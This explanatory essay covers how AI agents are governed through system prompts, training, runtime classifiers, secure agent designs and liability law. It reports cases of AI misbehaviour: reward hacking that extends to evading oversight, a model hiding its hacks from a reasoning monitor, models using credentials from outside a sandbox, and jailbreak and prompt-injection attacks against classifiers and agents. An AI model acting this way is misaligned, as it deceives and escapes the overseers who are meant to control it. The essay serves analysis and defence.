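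Compliance also depended on wording, even between versions that a lawyer would regard as nearly the same rule. Models complied 78.3 percent of the time when a system prompt stated its rule plainly, and 93.2 percent of the time when it added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule.

Models obeyed system prompts that prohibited every tool call only 53.2 percent of the time. An operator who wants no tool calls is better off leaving the tools disconnected, which works every time.

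The best overall score was 97.8 percent. If an agent resisted each conflict independently at that rate, it would have about a 33 percent chance (0.978⁵⁰) of resisting 50 in a row. A fraudster can keep sending invoices that contain conflicts, even though most invoices contain none.

OpenAI acknowledges the gap between the ranking and its models' behavior. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the wrong behavior, and that it cannot cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave wrongly in a new situation. The October revision did not close the gap. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec."

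### What researchers claim that instructions can do

Governments have become interested in system prompts, partly because officials can read them. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) asked whether the research justifies that interest. They searched the Scopus database for work from 2022 to 2025 and found 923 records. After removing duplicates and other unsuitable entries, they screened 746 abstracts, read 373 papers in full and kept 287.

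The study counted an instruction as "system-level" if it persists across conversations, has its own rank, or settles conflicts between other prompts. It extracted claims from each paper about what such instructions are for, and marked whether each claim supported or undermined that goal. The claims fell into eight categories. The first six concern the AI system's behavior, and the last two concern the prompts themselves.

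| Goal | Claims in favor | Claims against |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Stating values explicitly reduces unsafe outputs | Some models remain unsafe despite explicit directives, and prompts can add bias |
| Accessibility | People can reconfigure a model by editing ordinary text | People who can read the text still can't predict its effect |
| Adaptability | Roles and policies fit a model to a particular job | Models lose track of instructions in long conversations, and assigned roles may have largely random effects |
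| Performance | Specific instructions raise accuracy | Retraining can work better, and some studies find no effect |
| Stability | Ranking instructions keeps behavior consistent | Models sometimes follow lower-ranked instructions more reliably than higher ones |
| Security | Defensive prompts block many attacks | Attackers can extract prompts, or use a system prompt as the attack |
| Implementation | Repeated revision and automated tools produce better prompts | Automated prompts can drift from their intended meaning, and handwritten ones lack a clear path to improvement |
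| Auditability | Documentation and standard tests make prompts traceable | Frequent edits make it hard to establish which version was active |

The review collected claims without rerunning the experiments, so it can't give a failure rate. The papers also studied different models and tasks, so two contradictory findings may each be correct for their own case. But an official reading a prompt usually can't tell which case applies.

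Neumann and colleagues conclude that policy rests on the assumptions that people can infer what a system is meant to do from its instructions and that they can predict what it will do, and that neither assumption reliably holds. They warn of a "false sense of control," in which policymakers believe they have dealt with a risk because the right sentence is in the prompt. A company could satisfy a disclosure rule with a carefully drafted prompt while its system behaved quite differently. Because prompts are so easy to change, people may start using them for purposes they don't suit.

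They add that more capable models won't solve the problem. That seems too strong a claim about obedience, since the best models in *IH-Benchmark* came close to full compliance. But even if a model obeyed perfectly, an official who inspected one prompt would still miss the instructions other companies had added and any later changes.

### What the United States and the European Union ask for

Neumann and colleagues found only eight government documents that explicitly address system-level instructions. Singapore's draft testing guide, for example, proposes checking how system prompts affect data disclosure. The two most detailed approaches come from US procurement and the EU's code for large AI models.

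Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, issued in July 2025, covers language models that federal agencies buy. Its two principles are that models should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Under the second, developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order directs officials to let vendors meet the transparency part of this principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents, and to avoid demanding model weights where practicable (Federal Register, 2025).

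The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules that December. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, resources for users, and a way to report bad outputs. System prompts fall instead under "enhanced" transparency, which an agency may request if its planned use calls for it. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

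Neumann and colleagues think the memorandum assumes that inspecting a prompt's language is enough, because system prompts don't appear under its heading on model evaluations. That reading is a little harsh, since the same optional tier lets agencies request bias test results, and a footnote suggests asking for updated disclosures when a vendor adds new features. But nothing requires an agency to test the model with the disclosed prompt in place, so it could accept the prompt without ever learning whether it works.

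The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. According to Neumann and colleagues, the Code's chapter on the most advanced models calls for evaluation teams to receive a "model specification" that includes the principles a model should follow, how to prioritize them, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt.

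This is a better use of a prompt, because testers can compare the stated intention with what the model does. The Code still relies on the prompt representing the intended behavior well. Neumann and colleagues point out that it doesn't require a history of changes or a new evaluation when the prompt changes. Even a thorough evaluation could therefore be out of date within a day. They also point out that the Code doesn't address prompts that combine layers written by several companies.

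### Two edits to Grok

Editing a prompt can quickly change how a public system behaves, as happened in 2025 with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In February, Grok briefly avoided unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, explained that an employee had instructed it to ignore sources that mentioned either man spreading misinformation, and that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out (*xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*).

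In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement reproduced by VentureBeat that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt of Grok's response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and xAI said this violated its policies and values.

xAI already had a review process for edits to Grok's prompts, but whoever made the change got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised additional checks, a team to watch for problems around the clock, and publication of Grok's prompts so that outsiders could comment on each change.

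By xAI's account, nobody had retrained the model in either case, so the episodes are good evidence that instructions can strongly affect behavior, which the mixed research might otherwise lead one to doubt. They also show that anyone with access to the prompt file can edit it quickly, so an employee could make the February change and xAI could quickly undo it.

### When an instruction is enough

A company can change a prompt in minutes, while retraining a model takes longer and passing a new statute takes longer still. Managers, customers and regulators can also read a prompt, which they can't do with a model's weights. These advantages matter when a mistake does little harm or when the company can't list the relevant cases in advance. The furniture maker can sensibly use its prompt to tell the agent how to write to suppliers or what makes a delivery date suspicious.

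The bank account check and the payment limit belong in the gate, because a single failure could be expensive. Repeating them in the prompt is still worthwhile, because an agent given the limit will usually ask for approval without first attempting a forbidden payment.

The prompt file also needs protection. Neumann and colleagues recommend recording and justifying each change, testing prompts against clear thresholds before release, and checking how instructions from different companies interact. The furniture maker could require a second person to approve every edit, then test the agent on old invoices, including some with hidden text, before the new version goes live. The approval has to be a hard constraint in the software that stores the prompt, because Grok's review process failed when somebody bypassed it.

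## How does runtime control compare with training the weights?

An agent follows written instructions only to the extent that training has disposed it to. Developers start with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, then use further training to shape its behavior. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they collect prompts with approved responses and adjust the weights to make those responses more likely. For the furniture maker's agent, one example might be an invoice whose bank details have changed, paired with a response that queries it. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software adjusts the weights to raise the average score. The grader may be a person, a program or another model.

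Developers can also base training on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic has used for its Claude models, a model judges and rewrites responses according to a list of principles, and these judgments and rewrites become training data. The principles affect behavior only through that data.

It is not always obvious which training stage produced a behavior. According to Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, most of the safety-related properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. This surprised the researchers, who warned that it might not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

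### How far a disposition spreads

The main advantage of a trained disposition is that it extends beyond the training examples. An agent trained to treat unexpected changes to bank details as suspicious may do the same with an urgent request for gift cards, even if its training included no such request.

Unwanted behavior learned in training can also spread to other tasks. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by altering the tests that check a program. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models to do this on tasks where it caused minor harm. Successful reward hacking on tasks where it caused serious harm then rose from 28 to 78 percent. When they trained models only on tasks without oversight, hacking that required the model to evade oversight rose from 23 to 50 percent. The tasks were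 synthetic and similar in structure, so the behavior generalized less broadly than the task labels suggest.

Other training has had milder results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an experiment that used reinforcement learning to train two open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a large set of coding tasks that they could cheat on. The researchers looked for other dangerous tendencies and found no egregious ones. The two experiments used different models and training methods, so their results don't contradict each other, but a developer planning a new training run would struggle to predict which result to expect.

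### Why training is hard to verify

A developer has to test a model to find out what it has learned, and tests can't cover every situation. The developer can also inspect the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but training can make it unreliable as evidence.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a LessWrong thread, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Mentions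 stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, so the penalty was probably the cause.

If the model hacked 100 tasks at the start, and the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent as the signs of hacking, silent hacks would have quadrupled, from about 11 of the first 100 to 46 of the 126 at the end. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem was shrinking. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

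A monitor can read the same reasoning at runtime without this side effect, because blocking an action leaves the weights unchanged. This advantage is lost if the developer later uses the monitor's verdicts to grade the model in training.

### Weights and runtime controls compared

| | Trained weights | Runtime controls |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every response, wherever the model runs | Only the requests and actions that pass through a check |
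| Speed of revision | Slow, because the developer must retrain the model and test it again | Minutes for a coded rule, longer for a classifier |
| Verifiability | Testing on samples | Reading the code of a rule, but only sampling for a classifier |
| Cost | Mostly in advance, with little added per use | Computing time on each request, plus delays and false alarms |
| Portability | Every copy of the model has the disposition, until someone retrains it | The same gate can work with different models, but a copied model leaves it behind |
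| Novel cases | The model extends what it learned, sometimes wrongly | A gate misses unlisted cases, or blocks all of them |

Updating a classifier also takes training, but the classifier is usually smaller than the model it guards, and retraining it can't damage that model's other abilities. This is partly why Anthropic could bring Fable 5 back with a new classifier less than three weeks after suspending it.

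The furniture maker could keep its permission gate if it switched to another developer's model. The old model's tendency to query odd invoices wouldn't transfer, so the company would have to test whether the new model had a similar one.

### The same model with and without a filter

Experiments that keep the model fixed give the clearest evidence of what a filter adds to training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, such as recipes for mustard (allowed) and mustard gas (forbidden). They had a language model generate sample conversations from the list, then translated, paraphrased and disguised them. They used these conversations to train one classifier to screen requests and another to score each response as the model wrote it, so the system could stop partway through an answer.

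Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the main comparison. The company generated 10,000 *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Training alone stopped only 14 percent, but that figure understates training's value in ordinary use because the set included many of the most effective attacks then known.

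With the filter, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. That is about 19 conversations, and the increase was not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7 percent.

Human attackers are a harder test. An early prototype withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts by 183 people to break it, but it refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Sharma and colleagues traced one apparent success to an error in the surrounding software, which briefly kept sending text to the user after the classifier had flagged it.

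In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a newer version of its classifiers, and 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across a whole subject. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the test, but in production it could have updated them after seeing the first successful attacks.

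The two classifiers also had a shared weakness, since a disguised request and a disguised answer could each look harmless alone. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced them with one classifier that reads the request and response together. This made the filter about 50 percent more expensive to run, so they added a cheap first check called a *probe*. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers known as activations. The probe turns them into a probability of harm:

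*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The larger classifier runs only on conversations that the probe flags as suspicious, and a weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the system blocks them.

Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to the larger classifier and flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1 percent.

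Anthropic describes the refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. But the paper's version of the older system refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, and the new rate is only about a third lower than that. The new system's large saving is in computing.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability, compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts on the older one. At the older system's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average. Assuming the attempts were independent, they would have had about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none even if the new system were no harder to break. The new system is probably harder to break, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate how much harder.

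Disguises that get past a filter can also make the model's answers worse. In a test of two disguises, Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. An attacker who succeeds may therefore get unreliable help, although the gap between the two scores suggests better disguises are possible.

### Agents that are secure by design

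A system called CaMeL limits what planted instructions can affect, rather than trying to detect them as a classifier does. It uses two language models. One reads the user's request and writes a plan without seeing any untrusted material. The other reads the untrusted material but can't use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan and records where each piece of data came from.

For the furniture maker, the plan might be to extract the amount from the invoice, compare it with the purchase order and pay the supplier. Hidden text in the invoice could not add a step, because the planning model never reads the invoice, but it could still supply a false account number. The software would record that the number came from an email, and a rule could stop the payment tool from accepting account numbers from emails.

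*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) summarizes tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data that agents use. CaMeL was substantially more secure than three simpler defenses, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. The first of these defenses limits the agent to the tools it seems to need, the second marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, and the third repeats the user's request after that text. The last two still rely on the model to respond as intended.

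Fixing an agent's plan in advance necessarily makes the agent less useful. A fixed plan works for handling an invoice, but not for a request to "deal with whatever is in my inbox," because the right steps depend on what the emails say. Another difficulty is that, in a team of agents, a planted instruction can pass from one agent to another.

### Is safety a property of the model?

CaMeL can make an agent safer without making either of its models harder to fool. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had already made a general case for putting defenses outside the model, arguing that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have.

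Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing. A phishing email might mention a deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as thousands of legitimate emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all. The same applies to disinformation. A model that never stated a falsehood could still summarize accurate news stories for someone who planned to present them misleadingly. They cite research that found true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did.

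They concluded that defenses against misuse should mostly be placed where the attack reaches its target, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also saw an advantage in hosting a model, because the operator can review an account's whole history. The operator can judge a user's purpose much better from hundreds of requests, perhaps together with a real attack that used the outputs, than from one request.

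Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included nonconsensual intimate images, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject consented. They added that many developers block all nudes, and called this a worthwhile tradeoff.

A blanket refusal can sometimes make a model safer even when it lacks context, but how well this works depends on how much legitimate use the refusal blocks. Refusing all requests for nudes affects most users little, while refusing all requests involving emails would make a model useless for office work. Biology falls in between, which helps explain why Anthropic blocks professional virology for the public but lets vetted organizations apply for access, with the vetting supplying some of the missing context.

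The phishing argument also counts against many runtime controls. A classifier that reads the same innocent-looking email has no more information than the model that wrote it. The tests of Constitutional Classifiers don't address this objection, because they used questions that were dangerous in themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports using controls that have more information, such as a permission gate that can check the supplier register.

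A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepted many of these points but objected to the blanket conclusion. It argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that choosing between them requires judgment in each case.

The strongest reason to train the model is that people have to specify runtime constraints in advance. Suppose a supplier accidentally attaches its employees' medical records to an invoice. The furniture maker's gate has rules about payments and bank details, but none about medical records. If the agent's approved actions include forwarding invoices to colleagues, the gate will let it forward the records too. A well-trained model might notice the mistake and tell the supplier. The company could prohibit all forwarding, but it would lose a useful function to prevent a rare error.

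Runtime constraints also give no protection once someone steals or downloads the weights and runs them elsewhere, whereas a trained disposition remains in the weights. A determined person may be able to remove the disposition with further training, but it still shapes how the model behaves for everyone who doesn't try.

Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and said their argument applied less strongly to accidents and planted instructions. Agents have made this qualification more important. A phisher has reason to hide the context from the model, while the furniture maker wants its agent to have the purchase orders, emails and payment history. The argument is convincing for users who conceal their purpose, but much weaker for an agent's own mistakes, because better judgment in the model can prevent that harm directly.

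### Where each depends on the other

The classifier experiments changed the filter while keeping the model the same. Anthropic has also compared several models in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the newest model was less likely to break out. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2.

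The models differ in many ways, so the test can't show which change in training caused the difference. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

Even so, the figures illustrate how a model's disposition affects the limits around it. The chance of a breach is

P(breach) = P(attempt) × P(limit fails, given an attempt).

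If a stronger sandbox fails in 1 percent of escape attempts, a model that tries to escape in 39 percent of 10,000 scenarios like these would make 3,900 attempts and succeed about 39 times. A model that tries in 3.1 percent would make 310 attempts and succeed about 3 times. The operator would also have 310 alerts to investigate instead of 3,900, which matters when people have to review them. The failure rate might be higher than 1 percent, though, because a capable model that seldom tries to escape might do so mainly where the sandbox is weakest.

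Runtime controls that include classifiers depend more directly on training, because a classifier learns from examples and can generalize as badly as the model it guards. Probes depend on training even more closely because they use the guarded model's own activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This helps explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked so well, since layers protect better when they make different mistakes. But the numbers in *w* fit only one model, so if the furniture maker's supplier switched models, it could keep the permission gate but would have to train a new probe.

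## What do liability rules add?

Permission gates and classifiers cost money, and a company has little reason to pay for them if other people bear most of the harm its agent does. Liability rules change this by making the company pay damages, so they regulate the agent indirectly.

The furniture maker would protect its own bank account regardless of the law. Liability matters more when an agent can lose somebody else's money. Suppose a bookkeeping firm runs an accounts-payable agent for several hundred clients, and one planted instruction could make the agent send $20 million of their money to a fraudster.

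### When is a missing safeguard negligent?

*Negligence* means harming someone by failing to take the care the law requires, usually reasonable care. Under *strict liability*, the defendant pays for the harm no matter how careful they were.

Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while nobody was on board to look after it. A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

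*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose a permission gate would cost the bookkeeping firm $200,000 a year, including the staff time spent on wrongly blocked payments. It would cut the yearly chance of the $20 million loss from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected saving is $300,000 a year (0.015 × $20 million), which is more than the gate costs, so the firm is negligent if it leaves the gate out.

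A firm that installs the gate has probably taken reasonable care, so under a negligence rule it owes nothing if a fraud gets through. Under strict liability it would pay for that fraud, at an expected cost of $100,000 a year. Both rules give the firm a reason to install the gate. Strict liability also gives it a reason to look for safeguards that no court has thought of yet, or to use the agent for fewer clients.

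Companies rarely know these probabilities. If the gate only cut the chance of loss to 1 percent, it would save exactly what it costs, and any estimate about rare frauds could easily be off by half a percentage point. Courts also judge the precaution after the loss, which may then look more predictable than it was. In practice, judges and juries seldom do this calculation. They ask whether a reasonable company would have taken the precaution, and often consider evidence about what similar companies do.

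### Missing guardrails as design defects

Under product liability law in many US states, a product has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of harm and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. A chatbot without an age check might be defective because its maker could have added one. Comparing the two designs closely resembles applying the Hand test for negligence, so liability for design defects is less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests.

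These rules apply to products, and US courts have generally refused to treat ideas as products. In 1991, a federal appeals court ruled for the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia after two readers relied on it and ate poisonous mushrooms.

Lawsuits against Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, raised the question of whether a chatbot is more like an appliance or a book. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her teenage son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to KEYT, she alleged that the company lacked proper safety measures and did not respond adequately when he began expressing thoughts of self-harm.

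In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from its defects, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

Humanoid Liability, a website about such cases, overstates the ruling by saying it established that chatbots are products subject to strict liability. Character.AI had asked the court to dismiss the case, so Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, and one district judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

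Conway's distinction makes it easier to sue over missing deployment architecture than over the model's words. A plaintiff can describe an age check or a crisis alert as a missing part of the app, but a complaint about what a character said is more like a complaint about the contents of a book. Trained weights are harder to classify because they are part of the app but affect users mainly through its words.

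Congress could settle the question. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, proposed classifying AI systems as products and letting people sue developers over defective designs. Suits have continued meanwhile. *Humanoid Liability* lists seven that the Social Media Victims Law Center filed against OpenAI in November 2025, and the law firm Gibbs Mura filed another over Character.AI in August 2026 (*Character.AI Lawsuits for Child and Teen Harm*).

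In October 2025, a year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced a design change that would bar teenagers from talking to its chatbots. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company was under pressure from both lawsuits and regulators, so the change can't be attributed to liability alone.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' suits. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. In *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, Calvert (2026) expected Garcia's case to be among those settled. If it settles, no jury will decide whether the missing safeguards made the app defective.

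### When the company has too little to lose

A court can use the Hand test to decide what the bookkeeping firm should have done, but the test predicts what the firm will do only if the firm can pay for the whole loss. If the firm has just $5 million, a court can't collect more than that, so the gate saves the firm only 0.015 × $5 million = $75,000 a year and still costs $200,000.

The table shows what each choice would cost per year under strict liability, adding the price of the gate to the expected damages.

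| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Firm that can pay $20 million | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Firm that can pay $5 million | $100,000 | $225,000 |

The poorer firm will leave the gate out, even though its clients face the same danger. Those clients can expect to lose $300,000 a year that nobody will repay, which is 2 percent of the $15 million shortfall. With these numbers, any firm with less than about $13.3 million to lose would make the same choice. Under a negligence rule, installing the gate would also free the poorer firm from paying for the remaining frauds, but that only raises its saving to $100,000.

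A startup's valuation is a poor guide to what injured people will be able to collect from it. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reports that it estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million.

Character.AI's bankruptcy is weak evidence that liability can bankrupt an AI company, because lawsuits were only part of the company's trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing that attributes the bankruptcy to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, according to the company's filings, the business would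 have been unsustainable even without its legal problems.

The bankruptcy is more informative about who gets paid. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposed selling its assets "free and clear" of claims as far as bankruptcy law allows. A buyer on those terms gets the platform without most of the old debts, and people with claims against the company have to seek payment from the sale proceeds and whatever else the company still owns.

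*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) lists winning bids of over $32 million for the platform and $20 million from Disney for a license and certain other assets. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, puts the cash part of the larger bid at $24.7 million and reports that a court will consider the sales on December 7 and 8. The two bids therefore total about $45 million in cash, less than the company's lowest estimate of its liabilities, and bankruptcy costs are usually paid before ordinary creditors receive anything. Families who settled may do better than other claimants because Google, which has plenty of money, is a party to the settlement.

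Compulsory insurance could restore the poorer bookkeeping firm's incentive to install the gate. If the law required $20 million of cover, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $400,000 without the gate and $100,000 with it. The $300,000 discount would more than pay for the gate. This only works if the insurer can check that the gate is running. Otherwise the firm could take the discount and switch the gate off.

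In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies. If an insurer adopts them, less money is available for victims unless the insured company buys separate cover, which some specialists sell. One startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes testing the agents' safeguards. Such an audit could give an insurer the information it needs to reward a company for installing a gate.

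### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has used legislation to settle the question Conway faced. Lawmakers designed its 1985 product liability directive for mostly physical, standalone products, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*. The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, explicitly covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault.

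Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control, so a developer can't defend an outdated classifier by showing that it worked well at launch.

Outsiders struggle to prove that a model is defective, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes, to present it in an understandable form. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The logs around an AI agent may therefore become important evidence, and a company that refuses a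 court's order to produce them risks having its product presumed defective.

The directive would not help the bookkeeping firm's clients. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data used professionally are excluded. Injury includes medically recognized psychological harm, so a family like Garcia's could claim. A company that loses money to a fraudulent invoice has to rely on its contract or on national negligence law.

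The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. EU countries must write them into national law by December 9, and many were far behind in late summer. By Reed Smith's count, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken only first steps, and five had made no known progress. A directive binds governments, so an injured person in a country that misses the deadline generally can't enforce it directly against a private company.

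National laws will also differ. The directive normally excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. AI developers may well use this defense when a model fails in a way no researcher had seen. Germany is keeping the defense for most products, while Finland will continue to exclude it.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, which could have helped businesses such as the bookkeeping firm's clients. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, and order disclosure about high-risk systems. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

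### Which agent did it?

Easier proof doesn't help a victim who can't tell whom to sue. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and recruits agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defense contractor's. Several of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say who was running the one that approved the connection.

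Arbel and colleagues divide the problem in two. *Thin identity* ties each action to a human principal, the person or company the agent acts for. The agent IDs and identity binding that Chan and colleagues proposed would help, much as banks' identity checks help investigators trace money. But anyone who might be liable has a reason to hide the connection, and creating another agent is far easier than setting up a shell company. Some systems may also have no identifiable owner.

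*Thick identity* distinguishes the agents themselves by sorting them into lasting units, each with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues want this because even a careful principal can't foresee or monitor everything an agent decides. They compare the agent to an employee who commits murder at work. The employer may be liable, but the law also needs a way to deter the employee.

A penalty only deters if it falls on the right agent, which Arbel and colleagues illustrate with identical twins. Suppose Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behavior. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, Anna will willingly take the blame so that Betty can continue, and the law has to treat them as one agent. Copies of an AI model could fit either case, and we can't tell which from the fact that they share weights.

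The proposed solution is an *Algorithmic Corporation*, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. An action would count as the corporation's only if it carried the corporation's digital certificate, and the AI manager could give other agents limited permission to use that certificate. Because the law would require identifiable human owners, every certified action would have a thin identity.

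Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop through competition. Almost any goal requires money and computing power, so an AI manager would avoid sharing control with agents that might spend the corporation's resources on something else. Corporations that shared control with the wrong agents would run out of money. The survivors are expected to behave like agents with coherent goals, and to take precautions because paying damages would reduce their resources.

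This would remove one obstacle to applying law directly to AI, which is that an agent owns nothing a court could take. But a corporation with few assets would have the same weak incentives as the $5 million bookkeeping firm. Competition also takes time to eliminate badly run corporations, which could hurt many people before they failed. In an online simulation by Arbel and colleagues, language models respond to changing legal penalties. This is some evidence that models can take penalties into account, but a long-running agent with real assets would be a much harder test.

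They also seem to underestimate what human liability can do. The bookkeeping firm can install a gate without knowing its agent's goals, and strict liability gives the firm a reason to keep looking for better safeguards. Thick identity would add most where no person or company had an affordable way to prevent the harm.

Even if a court can identify everyone involved, it still has to decide how much each party owes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) uses the term "many hands" for the way responsibility fragments when several companies build and run an agent. Each company may be partly right if, after a fraud, the bookkeeping firm blames the developer's training, the developer blames the harness, and the harness supplier blames the firm's system prompt.

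### Liability compared with architecture

A gate stops a payment before the money leaves, whereas liability prevents harm only if a company expects to owe damages and takes precautions. Character.AI banned teenagers only after deaths and lawsuits.

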